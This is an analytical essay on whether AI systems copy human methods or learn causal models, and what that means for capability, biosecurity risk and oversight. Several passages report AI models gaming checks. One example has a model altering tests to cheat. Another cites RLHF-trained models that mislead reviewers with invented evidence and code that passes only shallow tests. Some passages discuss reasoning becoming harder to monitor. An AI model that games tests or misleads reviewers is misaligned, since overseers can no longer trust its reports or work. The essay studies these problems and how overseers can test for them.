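The proof still relied heavily on people. According to Torres, Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated attempts, and the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. The proof therefore looks more like a combination of knowledge from many sources than like something learned from scratch, as AlphaGo Zero learned Go. But months of guidance are not always necessary, since most of the 377 mathematical results that OpenAI released in October took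 only a single prompt each.

Outcome feedback did not keep the proof short. A proof checker accepts any valid step, even an unnecessary one. The first version had about 17 million lines, and a shortened version five days later had about 76,000. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports checks of both. Most of the first version's length was therefore unnecessary for the result, though nobody has shown that any of it came from copied habits.

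A test result from September points to the same conclusion. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. The best score was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. The comparison with Feynman's students, who could solve only the kinds of problem they had practised, is hard to apply to a model that solves nearly all of these problems.

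Both the proof and the test allow fast, reliable feedback. A computer can check each step of a formal proof, and a program can compare a FrontierMath answer with the correct one. Developers can therefore train models on large numbers of similar problems without a person judging each attempt. A model that can run a proof checker can also discard approaches that fail. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from this training, because the models also learned from more text and had more computing power.

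### When feedback is slow

Work in the physical world usually produces feedback far more slowly. AlphaGo Zero played about 19 games a second during its three days of training. A laboratory with 100 benches, each producing one result a week, would need more than 900 years to collect as many results. A simulator can be faster, but it helps only if it is accurate. AI agents found the ART enzyme system in less than a day, but the laboratory work to establish what it does is still unfinished.

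Biology also raises worries about dangerous capability, because some laboratory skills could help somebody make a weapon. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models would help beginners acquire such skills. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and leading language models. The models had no safety classifiers, which normally block dangerous requests. The participants worked on five tasks for eight weeks without human guidance.

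The main measure was completion of three core tasks. Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed them, a difference well within chance. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with models and 12% without. The models' strong scores on written biology tests were therefore a poor guide to how much they would help beginners in the lab.

The models may still have helped. In the task with the clearest difference, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and the group with models got further through the work at 21 of 22 recorded steps. A pooled analysis estimated that success on a typical task was about 1.4 times as likely with models, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So few people completed the core tasks that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

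Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations may convey some laboratory skills better than text does. The trial did not test that explanation, but if correct, it would support the view that a model is limited by its examples, because a language model has little to learn from when people rarely put a skill into words. Participants also had trouble getting accurate answers, and many may not have recognized the wrong ones.

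The trial tested models from mid-2025, and much stronger ones are now available. Its participants were beginners working by hand, so it doesn't show what an expert could do with the same help or what a model could do with automated equipment. In some respects the trial was easier than real misuse, because the organizers supplied the laboratory and materials and divided the work into separate tasks. The trial is good evidence that those models did not turn most beginners into capable laboratory workers within eight weeks, but weak evidence about any lasting limit.

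### Harm from methods that already work

A system that can only match people can still be dangerous, because some of the methods it can copy already do harm. Suppose a criminal's standard message persuades one recipient in 1,000 to reveal a password. A program that copies the message without understanding why it works could send it to ten million people and obtain about 10,000 passwords. If the program also copies a pointless greeting that the criminal always used, the attack is no less harmful.

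Coding agents likewise completed their tasks about as often with unneeded precautions as without them. Copied features can slow a system down, as when robot arms copied the pace of their remote operators, but developers have found ways to remove that delay. A low responsiveness to reasons, R, therefore does not mean that a system is safe.

Copying limits dangerous capability more when the situation changes. A break-in method that depends on a particular flaw stops working when the owner repairs the flaw, but a pure imitator may keep trying it. This helps defenders only if they make changes, and many computers have the same flaws for years.

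### The risk in replacing imitation with reward

Reinforcement learning can remove copied features that lower the score, but it also removes a safeguard of imitation training, which penalizes a system for doing things that people would not do. Reinforcement learning penalizes those things only if they lower the score. For example, the neutron instrument earned a huge score from a leaking beam, though no engineer would have accepted it as a solution.

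Cohen and Hutter consider reinforcement learning more dangerous than imitation. A system trained this way might understand what its developers want and still do something else, because training selected its actions for their score. The more capable it becomes, the more ways it may find to raise the score without doing the intended work.

Developers often combine the two methods by rewarding a high score while penalizing departures from the model that imitation produced. In the standard version, the ideal result gives each action a probability proportional to

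p₀ × e^(r/β)

where p₀ is the imitator's probability of taking the action, r is the action's score, and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the imitator would cheat on a programming task, by altering the tests, once in 1,000 attempts, and cheating scores half a point more than honest work. With β at 0.5, the system would cheat in about 0.3% of attempts. With β at 0.05, it would cheat in about 96%.

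A strong penalty therefore keeps the cheating rare, but it would hold back an honest new method just as much if that method were equally rare in the imitator's behaviour and also scored half a point more.

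## What copying shows about causal understanding and oversight

A system that copies a useless step may lack a causal model of its task, or it may have one and not use it. A causal model represents what influences what, so a system can use it to predict what would happen if somebody changed something. For example, low air pressure moves a barometer's needle and also tends to bring rain. Anyone who knows this can predict that pushing the needle by hand will not change the weather.

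### What coping with change requires

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove mathematically that an agent needs causal knowledge to do well under a wide enough range of changes. An agent here is anything that makes decisions in pursuit of a goal. They measure its performance by regret, δ, the gap between its expected score and the best expected score possible.

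According to the theorem, if δ stays small after every change in a large family of changes, someone who saw only the agent's decisions could reconstruct an approximate causal model of its environment. The model becomes exact as δ approaches zero. When δ is small, the model's errors are at most roughly proportional to δ, and it may omit weak influences. The converse also holds, since an accurate causal model is enough to work out good decisions after a change.

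The proof looks for points where the agent's decision switches. Suppose, with invented numbers, that carrying an umbrella costs 1 unit, getting wet without one costs 4, and it rains on 20% of days. The best policy is to carry an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 25%. A tester announces that a machine will make it rain with probability p and will otherwise leave the weather alone. If q is the natural chance of rain, the new chance is

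p + (1 − p)q

With q at 0.2, an ideal agent starts carrying the umbrella when p passes 1/16, because 1/16 + 15/16 × 0.2 = 0.25. A tester who knew the costs but not q could calculate q from the value of p at which the agent switches. The tester then announces that someone has fixed the barometer's needle at "storm" and repeats the experiment. If the agent still switches at 1/16, it is acting as if the needle has no effect on the rain. An agent that mistook the needle for a cause of rain might carry the umbrella even when p is zero.

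The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The changes must cover every variable in the environment, including those the agent cannot see. They include fixing a variable's value, shifting it, and choosing at random between such changes.
- The agent knows which change has occurred. This makes its task easier, so an agent that had to notice the change for itself would need at least as much knowledge.
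- The best decision depends on how the environment behaves.
- The decision does not affect the environment. Carrying an umbrella meets this condition, but driving a car does not. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to cases like driving, but they do not prove it.

A follow-up paper, *General agents contain world models* (2025), adds that different abilities require different amounts of causal knowledge. An agent that cares only about the immediate result of each action can behave perfectly without learning how its actions change the environment.

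In the theorem, learning a causal model means only that the agent's decisions contain the same information as the model. The agent need not store anything like a diagram of causes, and it may be unable to explain its decisions.

In many of the experiments on copying, researchers changed one thing and the system failed. Such a system does not have low regret under every change, so by the theorem it may lack a complete and accurate causal model. It may still have most of one. An agent could represent 50 influences correctly and one incorrectly, and a tester who happened to test only that one would see only the failure. Richens and Everitt expect agents that cope with fewer changes to have partial causal knowledge. A system can also have the relevant information and not act on it, like the robot arm that went to an object's old place despite having located the object. Similarly, passing one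 paired test is evidence about one influence, not the whole model.

### Predicting orbits without the law

An experiment now parallels Levine's example of a network that could predict the planets without finding the laws behind their motion. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a 109-million-parameter model on the orbits of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions in systems outside its training data.

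The researchers then trained the model further to output the strength of the sun's pull on a planet, and had a program search for a formula that matched its answers. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. On five samples of solar systems, the search returned five different formulas, all wrong. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on the distance. When they gave a simple comparison program the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found Newton's law from that program's answers every time.

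The comparison program had an advantage, because a small planet's orbit does not reveal the planet's mass. To allow for this, the researchers supplied two known forces from each test system, so that only the distance varied. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, and the search again returned a wrong formula. These checks provide good evidence that the model did not use Newton's law. The five formulas are weaker evidence that it had learned five other laws, because a search that fits a formula to inaccurate answers may only be describing the errors in each sample.

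Vafa and colleagues found a similar gap with Othello, a board game in which players turn over each other's pieces. They trained models to predict the next move from previous moves, and the models' top predictions were legal more than 99% of the time. When one model then had to reconstruct the board, it often got some squares wrong, but the legal moves on its mistaken board frequently matched those on the real one. The model had kept enough information to predict legal moves, which was all its training rewarded.

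To measure this more generally, the researchers trained 100 copies of each model on small invented tasks and checked whether the copies treated identical boards alike and different boards differently. This probe can understate what a model has learned. A transformer trained on Othello moves did no better on its measures than an untrained one, yet it learned to tell which colour had more pieces with 96% accuracy, against 75% for the untrained one. The probe also requires the researcher to name the causal model in advance, so if a system has learned something else, the probe can't identify it.

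In a smaller experiment, the researchers gave three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a planet's positions and ten values of the force, labelled only as "outcomes". Most of the models' estimates of the other force values were poor. Newton's law would have appeared many times in their training data, so they probably failed to recognize that it applied. The test covered only five solar systems, and much stronger models have since replaced all three.

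### Kepler's model or Newton's

*From Kepler to Newton*, a reply by Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), traces much of the failure to the model's design. The original model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token. The model wasn't given the information that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001, so it had to learn the layout of space from the data. The researchers found that the published model had learned this layout only roughly, so it couldn't measure distance well enough to calculate a force that depends on it.

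They trained new models that received positions as ordinary numbers, and added small random errors to the past positions during training so that the models learned to tolerate their own mistakes. What these models learned depended on how many past positions they could see. The table shows how well a simple linear formula could recover two kinds of quantity from a model's internal state, where 1 means perfect recovery.

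| Past positions the model sees | Gravitational force | Shape of the orbit's ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The reason for the difference lies in the equation of motion. Over a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × (current position) − (previous position) + acceleration × Δt²

The position terms alone would continue the planet's motion in a straight line. A model given only two positions can improve on that line only by working out the acceleration, which gives it the force. With 100 positions, a model can instead fit an ellipse and continue the curve, as Kepler did.

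The model that saw 100 positions also made more accurate long-range predictions, so a developer choosing between the two by accuracy would have kept the one without Newton's law. Hiding the history improved the driving programs' driving, but here it made the forecasts worse even though it produced the more causal model.

Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based model would work better in situations unlike its training data, but they did not test this. Their task was also easier, because every planet orbited a sun of the same strength, so the models never had to infer a mass. The force can be read from a model's internal state, but showing that the model uses it would require changing that internal value and seeing whether the prediction changes.

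Newer tests measure whether learned models of an environment are good enough to plan with. In *stable-worldmodel* (2026), planning success fell sharply for most models after mild changes to features such as colour, shape, size or background. A model's accuracy in predicting what would happen was a poor indicator of whether its plans succeeded. These failures don't show which part of a system is at fault, since a change of colour can cause errors in the part that interprets images even if the system's model of the physics is sound.

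### Learning to experiment by imitation

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, found that a system can learn how to experiment by imitating experimenters, then use that method to discover causes that its training data did not contain. This contradicts some critics, who have concluded that because records of what happened often cannot show what caused what, a system trained only on records can never learn about causes.

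In their simplest test, five variables, A to E, influenced one another in a pattern that changed every episode. An expert program set each variable in turn, observed the effect on the others, and then chose the best action for raising a target variable. The researchers trained an agent only to predict the expert's actions. D never influenced E in the training episodes, even indirectly. They then tested the agent in episodes where D was the strongest influence on E, and asked it to raise E.

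The agent earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices matched the ideal ones more closely than did simple rules such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value. In another version with ten variables, a cue marked five as relevant, and the agent learned to experiment on only those five, including in combinations it had never seen.

Explanations helped in harder tasks. In one, the rewarded object was always unique in all three of shape, colour and texture, so agents could not tell from the examples which feature mattered. Agents that also learned to predict explanations mentioning shape later chose by shape, and those that learned to predict explanations mentioning texture chose by texture. Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text, was given four examples of an experimental method. It could apply the method to a feature that had not been relevant in any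 of them, but only when the examples included explanations or reasoning.

Lampinen and colleagues say this result requires that the demonstrations include experiments and that the agent can run its own when tested. Their environments were small, with a limited choice of actions. They expect a system to learn more robust strategies when it acts and receives feedback during training.

In the demonstrations, the expert's final action always depended on the experimental results, so an agent that ignored those results would have predicted the action badly. Imitation can therefore teach an agent to use evidence if the examples include decisions that the evidence changed. The research agents that ran tests and ignored the results may have learned from too few such examples.

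### Signs of care as evidence

Reviewers rarely have time to check everything, so they rely partly on signs of careful work, such as clear structure, error handling and a list of risks. These signs are useful if careful people produce them more often than careless ones.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all scripts are sound, and that thorough error handling appears in 80% of sound scripts and 20% of unsound ones. A reviewer who sees it can be 80% confident that the script is sound, because 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8. If a model adds the same error handling to 80% of its scripts whether they are sound or not, the reviewer's confidence should stay at 50%. The error handling is then no longer evidence that a script is sound, even if it works. Unneeded precautions in coding agents' work are close to this uninformative, since the agents pass the tests about as often with them as without.

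Training on human approval can make the problem worse. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024; a different Wen from the copycat study) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for outputs that people are likely to approve. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They paid people to judge the results, giving them three minutes per answer and ten per program.

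After training, human approval rose by 14.3 percentage points for the programs and by 6.0 or 9.4 points for the answers, depending on the reward, but correctness barely changed. With one reward, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The models had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and subtly faulty arguments.

In a pilot study for the programming experiment, reviewers wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. The trained model produced programs that passed every test the reviewers wrote but failed on harder cases. Its programs were also less readable and contained fewer of the common errors that reviewers look for. Although the reviewers could run the code, the share of their judgements that were wrong rose from 31.3%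 to 45.7%.

These figures come from small models now several years old, and from reviewers under time pressure. The outputs also became more convincing because of reward rather than imitation, since the change came after the models had finished learning from human examples. Later work makes the mechanism more plausible. In the 2026 experiments on OpenAI's o3, reinforcement learning made the model's coding style depend more on its predictions of what the grader would prefer. But reviewers who can see that a precaution is useless may mark it down, as the developers in *ParanoiaEval* did.

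### Does human review become a formality?

Monperrus (2026) argues in *The End of Code Review* that requiring a person to approve code written by agents is a "dead end". An agent can produce hundreds of lines that look right but contain a subtle error. The reviewer sees that the code is tidy and the tests pass, and approves it because checking it closely would take too long. As agents write more code, the review queue grows and each change gets less attention.

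The paper proposes that independent agents review most changes, with people deciding only the risky or uncertain ones. It acknowledges that a reviewing agent may share the blind spots of the agent that wrote the code, and suggests requiring several different models to agree. That would help only where the models' errors differ, as with the voting chess players. Models that learned from the same human reviews could all approve faulty code because it shows the same familiar signs of quality.

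The paper presents no new data. Its main evidence that reviewers miss deep faults is a 2015 study at Microsoft, which predates coding agents. That study is a good reason to doubt that human review ever caught most serious bugs, but it can't show that review gets worse when an agent writes the code. The experiment by Wen and colleagues supports that claim more directly, though only for models trained to pass superficial checks.

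### The case for plans in human form

Copying the form of human work also has advantages for oversight. The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents are safer than systems trained by reinforcement learning alone. A language agent stores its goals, observations and plans as ordinary sentences, which a person or another model can read before the agent acts.

Researchers used reinforcement learning to train an agent to open chests with keys in mazes with many chests and few keys. When they moved the agent to mazes with many keys and few chests, it kept collecting keys it did not need. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, who use this example, predict that a language agent in the same position would collect only as many keys as it could use, because it would understand that keys are a means of opening chests.

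Coding agents are language agents in this sense. In *ParanoiaEval*, they were far more responsive to reasons than the key collector but much less so than the prediction implies.

The philosophers also suggest asking a model for the pros and cons of its plan, and expect its answers to match how the plan would change in other circumstances. In one experiment, models gave reasons that left out what had influenced them. The philosophers reply that they could not reproduce the effect with GPT-4 and that the experimenters had used biased prompts. Since then, the arithmetic and maze experiments have shown that a model can write invalid steps and still reach the right answer. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

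Another of their premises is outdated. They argued that the language model inside an agent would struggle to pursue secret goals, partly because nothing would tell it that its text was controlling an agent. Developers now routinely tell models this, as Anthropic did in the shop experiment.

Readable plans can help an overseer even if they don't faithfully record the agent's thinking. If the agent carries out the plan it wrote, an overseer who reads "delete the old database" is warned of the deletion, whatever process produced that line. Plans are useful as warnings only to the extent that the agent follows them. An overseer can test this by editing a plan, for example by changing which folder the agent should use, and checking whether the agent's actions change to match.

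### What an overseer can test

A paired test is the most direct way to find out whether a step depends on its reason, but it requires someone who knows the reason and can change it without changing anything else. It also takes many runs. If a backup appears in 60% of scripts that need it and 30% of scripts that don't, 20 runs of each version are barely enough to distinguish the difference from chance. If the rates are 60% and 50%, it takes about 200 runs of each. The test also misses any reason the tester doesn't think of. For example, nobody watching the rats would have guessed that they were listening to the floor.

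Checking outcomes under changed conditions requires less insight into individual steps. The overseer moves the object, changes the software version or alters the physics, and sees whether the system still succeeds. This requires a reliable way to score success and a safe place for failures, which may mean building a simulator. These checks will not find harmless habits, and they are poor at judging precautions against rare faults. If a fault occurs once in 1,000 runs, 100 runs without the precaution have only about a 10% chance of including one, and it would take about 3,000 runs to raise that chance to 95%. Causing the fault deliberately is much quicker, if the overseer knows which fault to cause.

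The overseer can also ask the agent what a step is for, then remove the step to test the answer. Untested, the answer is weak evidence, because a model can copy a standard justification as easily as a standard step. If the agent says that the backup protects the user's settings when a save fails, the overseer can remove the backup, make a save fail, and see whether any settings are lost. If the program rebuilds the file anyway, the stated reason was wrong for this script.

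Removing steps one at a time can give the wrong answer about whether a step is needed when two steps do the same job. If a script backs up a file twice, removing either backup has no visible effect, and an overseer who therefore removes both leaves the file unprotected. For a plan with 20 steps, removing each step separately takes 20 tests, and removing every pair takes another 190. Removing comments and other conventions also shows little about their value, so the overseer has to ask the people who maintain the code whether they use them.
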